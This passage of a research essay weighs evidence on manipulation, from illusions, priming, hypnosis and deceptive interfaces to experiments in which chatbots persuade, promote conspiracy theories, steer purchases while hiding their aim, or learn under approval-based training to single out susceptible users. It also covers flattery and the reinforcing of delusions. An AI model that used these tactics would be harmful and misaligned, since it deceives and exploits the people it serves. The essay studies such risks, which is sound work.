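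The illusion therefore moved the students' answers from nearly always right to mostly wrong, in a direction the experimenters had chosen. By comparison, the faintest computed perturbations of photographs shifted people's choices by 2 percentage points. However, the illusion is in plain view, and its maker has little choice of effect, since it can change how large a circle looks but can't make people see a different kind of object.

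The experts did better on this test, with 49 percent correct. They were also somewhat better on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another (61 against 52 percent). On the Müller-Lyer illusion they did better only when the real difference between the lines was large, and on an illusion with two drawn tabletops they did no better. Wincza and colleagues take this as a sign that training can reduce susceptibility. But experts with more years of practice were no less susceptible than those with fewer, which gives some reason to doubt that explanation. People who see detail well may be more likely to choose the profession.

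Whether illusions affect action as well as perception is also uncertain, but the case that they leave action unaffected is weak. When people reach for an object, their fingers open in proportion to its size before they touch it. Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, hold that the illusion barely changes this opening because the brain guides the hand with a separate system. *Modal and amodal cognition* takes the opposite view and cites a replication by several laboratories in which the illusion affected grip about as much as perception. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that even in the original experiment, the effect on grip was about 65 percent of the effect on perception. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured perception. People in that experiment compared two discs, one made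 to look larger and the other smaller, so their judgments combined two illusions, whereas a hand reaches for one disc at a time.

Even a hand that opens too wide closes on the disc, because touch corrects the error. Similarly, when deciding which shelf to buy, a person who cares about its length will measure it, and the illusion then makes no difference to their choice.

### Subliminal messages and priming

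Priming means that one stimulus changes a person's response to the next. People recognise the word "nurse" slightly faster if they have just read "doctor", and psychologists have replicated this effect many times. Priming can occur even when the first word appears too briefly for people to report it. But in 1996, Anthony Greenwald, Sean Draine and Richard Abrams found that this subliminal priming largely disappeared if the second word came more than about a tenth of a second after the first.

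No sound evidence supported the most famous claim about subliminal influence. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised sales at a cinema by flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films. He later admitted that he had collected too little data to be meaningful. A more careful experiment by Johan Karremans and colleagues in 2006 found that subliminal flashes of a brand name made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were thirsty. Later experiments have had mixed results, so hidden words seem, at best, to influence which drink a thirsty person chooses.

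Psychologists have become less confident that priming can also change complex behaviour. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with infrared sensors instead of stopwatches and found no effect. In a second experiment, the students slowed down only when the experimenters had been led to expect it. Those experimenters probably gave unintended signals, so the students may have been responding to them rather than to the words.

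Other well-known results failed in larger tests. A 1998 study reported that people who imagined being a professor answered 13 percentage points more general-knowledge questions correctly than people who imagined being a football hooligan. When 23 laboratories repeated the study with about 4,500 people, the difference was 0.14 points. *Many Labs*, a 2014 project that retested 13 psychological effects in 36 groups of participants, found no sign that seeing a national flag or a picture of money changes people's political and economic attitudes. It did confirm anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. Unlike the failed effects, anchoring involves a number that people consciously read and use to answer the question.

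For about fifteen years, many psychologists believed that a few well-chosen words could change what people do without their knowledge. If that were true, a program that tested millions of words might find some with dramatic effects. Failed replications have removed most of the evidence for this belief, though they do not rule out every such effect.

### Hypnosis

Hypnosis is more powerful than priming, but it depends on the person's participation. A hypnotist asks someone to relax and concentrate, then suggests changes in what they feel or do, such as an arm becoming too heavy to lift. Standard tests count how many of about a dozen suggestions a person follows. Roughly 10 to 15 percent of people respond to most of them, and a similar share respond to almost none. Responsiveness to hypnosis is stable over time. When researchers at Stanford University retested 50 former students after 25 years,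 their old and new scores correlated at 0.71.

Hypnosis has real effects on responsive people. In a 2019 analysis of 85 pain experiments, Trevor Thompson and colleagues found that hypnosis with suggestions of pain relief reduced pain by about 42 percent in highly suggestible people and 29 percent in those of medium suggestibility. Hypnosis can also change responses that people normally cannot control. People usually take longer to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. When Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible people under hypnosis that the words would look like meaningless symbols, the delay disappeared.

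In 1965, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested whether hypnosis can make people act against their will. They told hypnotised participants to pick up what looked like a dangerous snake and to throw what the participants believed was acid at an assistant. Most obeyed, but so did people who had been asked to pretend to be hypnotised. Both groups probably trusted that a university experiment would not let anyone come to harm. The result is disturbing evidence of what people will do for an authority they trust, but it gives no reason to attribute their obedience to hypnosis.

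Hypnotic suggestions meant to take effect later have no special force either. In 1998, Amanda Barnier and Kevin McConkey gave people a stack of postcards to send back, one each day. Some received this as a suggestion under hypnosis and others as an ordinary request, which worked at least as well.

One effect of hypnosis, false memory, can outlast the session without the person's consent. People who try to recover memories under hypnosis often become more confident in what they recall but not more accurate, and they may accept details the hypnotist suggested. These false memories can persist for years, but the hypnotist usually creates them unintentionally and has only limited control over their content.

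### Defaults and deceptive interfaces

Interface designers can get a large share of people to do what the designers want, provided that the act is small. The clearest case is the default, the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a book chapter by the interface designer Harry Brignull, describes a test in which Chile's consumer protection agency showed different cookie consent requests to more than 70,000 people. The share who rejected tracking was 86 percentage points higher when it was off by default than when it was on by default.

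The default has a larger effect than almost any other in research on influence, because most people have no strong preference and want to get to the website. It also does not need to change the user's brain in any lasting way, because the company stores the consent, which remains valid after the user has forgotten the page.

Defaults have less effect when other people later check the choice. In a comparison of European countries, official consent to organ donation ranged from about 4 to 28 percent where people had to sign up and from 86 to nearly 100 percent where they had to object. The default changed the number of transplants much less. The economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually still ask the family, who may refuse because a default doesn't show what the person wanted.

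Changes of wording have much smaller effects. The British government tested eight versions of a web page that invited people to join the organ donor register after paying their vehicle tax. More than a million people visited the page. Of those who saw the plain version, 2.3 percent joined. The most effective version also asked visitors whether they would accept a transplant themselves, and 3.2 percent joined, so the question changed what about 1 visitor in 110 did. In another British test, 100,000 taxpayers received one of five reminder letters. The most effective letter told them that nine in ten people pay on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. The share who paid was 3.8 percentage points higher with this letter than with one that made only a general statement about paying on time.

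Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of deceptive designs in a 2021 experiment that offered Americans an identity-protection plan of doubtful value. About 11 percent accepted when the page was neutral. A mildly manipulative page, which labelled acceptance as "recommended" and added an extra step to refusing, raised this to about 26 percent. An aggressive version made people read through several more screens if they tried to refuse, and about 42 percent accepted. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild one caused hardly any resentment. The mild version may well be more profitable for a company that wants to keep its customers.

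The largest effects in this field often come from decisions with nothing at stake. Brignull's chapter also describes an experiment in which 200 students chose between magazine subscriptions without having to pay for them. When the list included a print-only subscription that cost as much as print and web access together, 84 percent chose the combined offer. Without that third option, 32 percent did.

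### Coercive persuasion

AI Impacts suggested human brainwashing as a guide to the limits of manipulation, and guessed that those limits would be fairly low. The word "brainwashing" came into English in the early 1950s, when Americans were trying to explain the behaviour of prisoners in the Korean War.

Chinese officials in Korean War prison camps used mostly ordinary methods. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners, described how the captors separated men from their officers, held back encouraging letters, rewarded informers and ran compulsory study groups. They first asked prisoners for trivial statements, such as that the United States was not perfect, then for longer and more public ones. Many prisoners cooperated to some degree, but when they could choose after the war, about 4,400 Americans went home and only 21 refused. Most of the 21 later left China.

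Captors had more success obtaining particular statements. Several dozen captured American airmen signed false confessions to taking part in germ warfare. Albert Biderman, who studied their cases for the US Air Force, found that isolation, exhaustion, threats and occasional kindness had usually been enough, without severe physical torture. The airmen withdrew the confessions once they were free. Possible punishment at home gave them a strong reason to do so, but there is little sign that they had come to believe what they signed.

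In the mid-1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied a more intensive programme, Chinese "thought reform", by interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it in prisons and colleges. In the prisons, cellmates denounced a new prisoner around the clock until he confessed, and then made him revise the confession for months or years. Nearly all the Westerners confessed to something. Many left prison confused about what was true, but only a few still held their captors' views when Lifton followed them up. He met these people after they had left China, so he would have missed anyone the programme had persuaded to stay.

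Religious and political groups that control their members' lives usually begin with volunteers. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, near London in 1979. About one in ten joined, and fewer than one in twenty were still full-time members two years later. Critics claimed that the workshops brainwashed people, but far more of those who attended should have joined if the workshops had bypassed their judgement.

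However, averages hide the worst outcomes. In 1978, more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died at Jonestown, their settlement in the Guyanese jungle, after their leader ordered them to drink poison. Armed guards surrounded them and about a third of the dead were children, so many of these deaths were murders. But some adults obeyed willingly. They had spent years in the group, given it their property and rehearsed the act, and they had no contact with anyone who might have disagreed.

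The US Central Intelligence Agency tried to find a faster method. From 1953 its MKUltra programme paid for research on drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, and gave LSD to people without their knowledge. Some of the cruellest work took place in Montreal, where the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to erase patients' habits with repeated electroshock and weeks of drugged sleep, then played them recorded messages thousands of times. Many patients suffered lasting memory loss. There is no good evidence that the messages produced the new behaviour Cameron wanted. By 1960 the agency had not found an effective truth drug.

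The CIA destroyed most of the programme's files in 1973, so nobody can be certain that every project failed. Judging by the files that survive, the researchers could damage a mind but not direct it, which is similar to the evidence on seizures.

This history supports AI Impacts' guess about lasting changes of belief, which were rare even when captors controlled a person's food, sleep and company. But people under that degree of control often did and said what their captors wanted, and a false confession can serve its purpose even if the prisoner never believes it. We also can't infer an upper limit on manipulation from this record, because the captors worked by trial and error on small numbers of people, many of whom saw them as enemies from the start. Someone the target trusts has a large advantage, as the Peoples Temple shows.

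### Strength, duration and choice of act

None of these techniques is strong in every respect that matters to a manipulator:

| Technique | Who responds | How long the effect lasts | What the manipulator can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| flashing images | about 1 person in 4,000 | usually minutes, though injuries can last | only that normal function fails |
| visual illusions | nearly everyone | as long as the person looks | the direction of an error in size or length |
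| subliminal words | many people, slightly | about a tenth of a second | a faster response to a related word |
| hypnosis | 10 to 15 percent strongly | mostly the session | experiences and acts the person accepts |
| preset options | most people with no firm preference | until someone changes the setting | one small act, or none |
| captivity and group control | many comply, few convert | mostly as long as the control lasts | statements and daily conduct |

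Seizures and illusions are hard to resist because they arise in parts of the visual system that knowledge and intentions barely affect. For the same reason, a manipulator cannot use them to produce a particular purchase or vote, which depends on what the person wants and believes. Techniques that produce a chosen act have to work through those wants and beliefs, so they can fail when people disagree, check the facts or lose interest.

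Manipulators have overcome that resistance in two ways. One is to ask for so little that people don't bother to object, as with a pre-checked box. This takes little effort and works on millions of people, and many small consents can add up to something valuable. The other is to control a person's surroundings so that they suffer for objecting and never receive contrary information. This can lead to much more serious acts, but until now it has required guards or a devoted community, and months or years of attention to each person.

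## Conversation with AI systems as a means of influence

Captors and recruiters needed months with each person, partly because they had to hear and answer every objection. A chatbot can answer objections from millions of people at once. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece. A short instruction is often enough to make it argue for a chosen position.

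Words can convey reasons, and a person may go on acting on a reason long after hearing it. Each of the person's replies also reveals which doubts remain, so a chatbot can adapt its next message. This makes the chatbot a closed-loop influence, unlike a leaflet, which is open-loop.

An AI system can influence someone in conversation without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which openly offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to examine them. Misrepresenting the facts counts as manipulation. Both can change an opinion, so the size of a change does not show which caused it.

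### What the replies add to a message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation, so an effect of 10 points means the average was 10 points higher, not that 10 percent of people changed sides.

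Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message raised participants' agreement by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models raised agreement by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did, so a message alone had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

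### Facts, true and false

The researchers also compared eight instructions for the models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, are well-known techniques, but both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

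A model's size mattered less than its later training. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

One part of the study came close to an adversarial search. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The trained copy stands in for a person during the search, as the learner model does in the reward games.

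This search added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8 that commercial models achieved. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' drafts were too similar to leave much choice. They expect a search across different strategies to do better, since theirs compared only replies to the same instruction.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was instructed to supply facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims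 would be inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to explain why such models are persuasive, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of good ones and make false ones instead.

Chatbots have much less effect on views about presidential candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris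 in about six minutes.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is not huge, but Vargiu and Nai note that it exceeds the average effect of political advertising. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which voters probably had weaker views.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Lin and colleagues also found that a model instructed to make no factual claims was much less persuasive. This is better evidence that factual claims persuade people than a correlation would be, because the researchers deliberately removed the claims. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones, even when instructed to stay factual.

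### Personal data

Many people fear that a chatbot will use what it knows about a person to find the argument that works on them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 820 people to debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about the other, such as age, gender and political affiliation.

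The published version of the experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 participants. When GPT-4 with personal data and the human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. The margin of error is wide, from about 56 to 72 percent.

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that GPT-4 without the data did not clearly beat people, and concludes that the data were crucial. That doesn't quite follow, because one result can narrowly reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even when the two hardly differ. The useful comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without them.

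In their much larger study of political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison for several models. Some received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were also trained on facts such as age and party. Personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The model may already get most of the useful information from the person's replies. But these models had only a few facts about each person, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot with a year of someone's private conversations.

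### AI systems against skilled people

In early 2025, chatbots were still no more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign videos and found no advantage for the chatbot.

Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested four of them on 12,988 people in August 2025. A video raised the share who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. A chat takes longer than a short video, so the chatbots may not persuade more per minute.

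In the same study, telling GPT-4.1 to use information reduced its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, which complicates the explanation that AI persuades through facts. The same instruction slightly increased the effect of the other three models.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested recent models against people competing for persuasion prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and were paid to research them. The table gives effects on the scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

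| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no sign that any of 275 persuaders was better than the average AI system.

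The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. When the AI systems had to write short replies and wait about as long as a person would, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

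Making even more claims may not increase persuasion much. Across the groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added a similar amount. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about 4 extra points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would require more than 110 claims, which is a lot to take in during a 14-minute chat.

Most of the effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Someone who wants a lasting change of opinion would probably have to repeat the conversation.

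### From opinions to actions

A manipulator usually wants someone to act, and changing that person's opinion is not always the best way to achieve this. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI models could get people in the UK to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

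The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning the next step, reached 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so much of the chatbot's success came from getting people to act on a view they already held.

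Chatbots can also raise money. In the last experiment of the contest with experts, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

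The largest effect on a choice comes from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, they asked people which books the system had favoured. The last column shows these answers scored from 0 to 100, with 0 for anyone who noticed no bias.

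| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| search results with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 percent | 2.9 |
| chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 percent | 3.6 |
| chatbot that argued for them | 61.2 percent | 17.9 |
| the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 percent | 35.1 |
| chatbot that argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7 percent | 9.5 |

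Position on the page had almost no effect in this study, but a few words of recommendation changed the choice of more than a third of the buyers. The researchers had picked the recommended books at random rather than on merit. The warning and labels reduced the effect by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Hiding its aim cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half. A perturbation budget, which limits how much a picture can be altered, similarly weakens the picture's influence in order to keep it unnoticed.

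The choice was also easy to influence. Few buyers could have had a firm preference among books they did not know, and when the researchers offered $1 instead of the chosen book, more than 60 percent took the dollar. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5 percent more of the people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave up their book. Those who kept it may have come to like it, or may not have cared enough to change their minds.

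### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average among people who held it. The effect had not faded two months later. Many people took this as good news because it suggested that evidence can persuade even committed believers. The study left open whether a chatbot could create such beliefs equally well.

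Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief in the direction the model argued.

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) |
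|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with orders to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

All the models except GPT-4o in the third row had permission to lie. On average, truth gave them no consistent advantage. GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, which lowered belief by 14 points.

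Making more false claims did not necessarily make a model more persuasive. Claude changed beliefs more than Gemini did when arguing for a theory, although 40.7 percent of Claude's checkable claims were false, compared with 88.6 percent of Gemini's. Even the version of GPT-4o that was required to be accurate raised belief slightly, by choosing true but misleading facts and leaving out the context. Checking each of its claims separately would not have exposed the deception.

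The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the model explained in a second conversation which of its claims had been false, belief fell below its starting level. Participants received this correction in the same session, as research ethics requires, so the experiment does not show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the last of the four studies, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, which could be due to chance.

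### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Two projects studied manipulation itself. In the smaller, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decisions with one of three assistants: a neutral one that tried to help, one that secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, or one that had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

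In personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 percent with the neutral one. In financial decisions, the figure was about 60 percent with either manipulative assistant and 28 or 36 percent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched.

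Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. But nobody stood to lose anything, so they had little reason to be careful. The neutral assistant also steered people towards the good option, so the gap between the neutral and manipulative assistants combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

In the larger project, from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to a model explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model that had a hidden aim but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the studies measured the chatbot's effect beyond that of ordinary biased information.

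The results varied by subject. In finance, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards and led more people to sign a petition. In health, neither version had a clear effect on what people did, and the version instructed not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing opinions.

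The study's design may explain part of the contrast between finance and health. The health cards claimed to show reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so the chatbot had less room to add to their effect. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training. The finding does not show that people are generally harder to manipulate about their health.

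Manipulative tactics did not reliably increase the model's influence. On public policy, where the researchers checked the transcripts, 30.3 percent of replies from the version explicitly told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent from the other version, but the two had similar effects. Explicit instructions to manipulate made a clear difference only to some changes of opinion in finance and health.

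Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other people or casting doubt on the person's surroundings was associated with more. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting, which would make the tactic look ineffective regardless of its actual effect.

Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another.

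### Long use, flattery and delusions

These experiments mostly lasted a few minutes, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day for months. A harmful influence can develop over that time without anyone planning it, because developers train the models on people's approval. If users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training makes such replies more common.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company said that a new training signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the training that limited flattery.

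Language models trained on user approval can also learn to single out vulnerable people. In a 2024 simulation, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

Suppose a manipulative reply raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. Using it on everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96 points. Using it only on the 2% of users who are susceptible raises the average by 0.02 points. The gain is tiny, but training rewards any improvement. Targeting these users is also hard to detect, since a random sample of 100 users would include only about two of them. The experiment used simulated users, so it does not show how common this behaviour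 is in real products.

The most serious concern is that a chatbot may reinforce a delusion, a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. In 2025, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged the idea and told her she was not crazy. She had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis, so the case cannot show how much the chatbot was to blame.

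In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill. Roughly 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with this many users will reach many people with delusions, even if it causes none. The estimate also misses users who did not reveal their symptoms. To find out whether chatbots cause new illness, researchers would need to compare the rates of new cases among users and otherwise similar non-users.

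*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. In their complaints, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The courts have yet to decide these claims. Even if they accept every one, the suits cannot show how often such harm occurs, because lawyers choose cases that ended badly.

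A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without steering the person toward a predetermined belief. The person supplies the idea, the chatbot agrees, and the person returns with a more elaborate version. As with flashing images, the worst harm may fall on a small number of susceptible people, without giving anyone control over what they do.

### Ordinary argument or exploited weakness

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots change opinions through ordinary argument. They usually persuade more when they supply more facts, and they lose much of their effect without facts. They also lose their advantage over skilled human persuaders when they have to write as slowly as people do. If chatbots worked by finding hidden weaknesses in each person, personal data and psychological tactics should have helped them much more than they did.

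However, people cannot easily tell good arguments from bad ones during a fast conversation. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a reason to agree, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. Listeners may also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If they do, a chatbot could exploit this weakness without knowing anything about them.

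Argument explains the results of the experiments on actions less well. People signed petitions in response to tactics familiar from fundraising and sales, such as asking for a small commitment first, rather than in response to facts. In the bookshop, the chatbot was probably persuasive because people tend to trust an adviser who seems to be on their side.

Chatbots that manipulate people mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, such as misplaced trust and limited time to check claims. These differ from the weaknesses of image classifiers, which respond to patterns that mean nothing to a human. Another person can read, examine and answer a chatbot's messages. But a message that misleads by exploiting trust is still manipulation, even if it looks like an argument.

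### No message that commands a person

None of these experiments found a short message that reliably makes a particular person do what its author wants. The 200-word political messages moved opinions by 6 or 7 points out of 100. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after a conversation with the strongest AI systems, and the rest still did not. Even in the bookshop, with almost nothing at stake, 39 percent of buyers did not choose the books the chatbot was promoting.

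Averages can hide large effects on individuals. After talking with GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation, which corrected the false claims. Changes this large were unusual. In the study with the unprotected GPT-4o, 7 percent of people moved at least 40 points towards the theory.

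An attacker could partly predict who would respond. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter of people and 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their views more. This would help an attacker choose whom to approach, but it is far from enough to predict how a particular person will respond.

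The published searches for persuasive messages have also been small. The program that ranked replies by their predicted effect chose among 12 to 20 drafts at each turn, while a search for an altered picture can take thousands of steps. A larger search might find stronger messages, but as with pictures, whoever ran it would have to test them on people to catch the predictor's errors.

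## What the findings mean for protection against AI manipulation

How much protection people need against manipulation depends partly on whether future AI systems will be much better at it than today's chatbots, and researchers disagree about that.

### How strong manipulation could become

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who worked on the altered-picture experiments, writes in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* that he expects AI to make targeted manipulation extremely effective. He points out that Twitter's software is primitive and only chooses among existing posts, yet it keeps him scrolling for hours. A future system could generate text, sound and video for one person, based on a record of that person's online activity. He asks readers to imagine an instantly attractive face recommending a soft drink on every website, or a game that times its rewards using a model of the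 player's mental state. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he says he "wouldn't stand a chance" against such media.

The timed rewards have the best support, since adversaries in the squares game strongly shifted players' choices without knowing anything about the players in advance. The altered pictures give him less support. During the talk, he showed two versions of an image, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and estimated that 50 percent more people raised their hands for the cat version, a split of 60 to 40. The experiment with 389 people found a split of 52 to 48 for changes of that size. A show of hands can easily be wrong by that much, especially when people can see each other vote.

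Sohl-Dickstein also calls for research on how a model's influence grows with its size, training and data about people. Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured part of this. They found that more computing power increased influence modestly, which suggests steady growth rather than a sudden leap.

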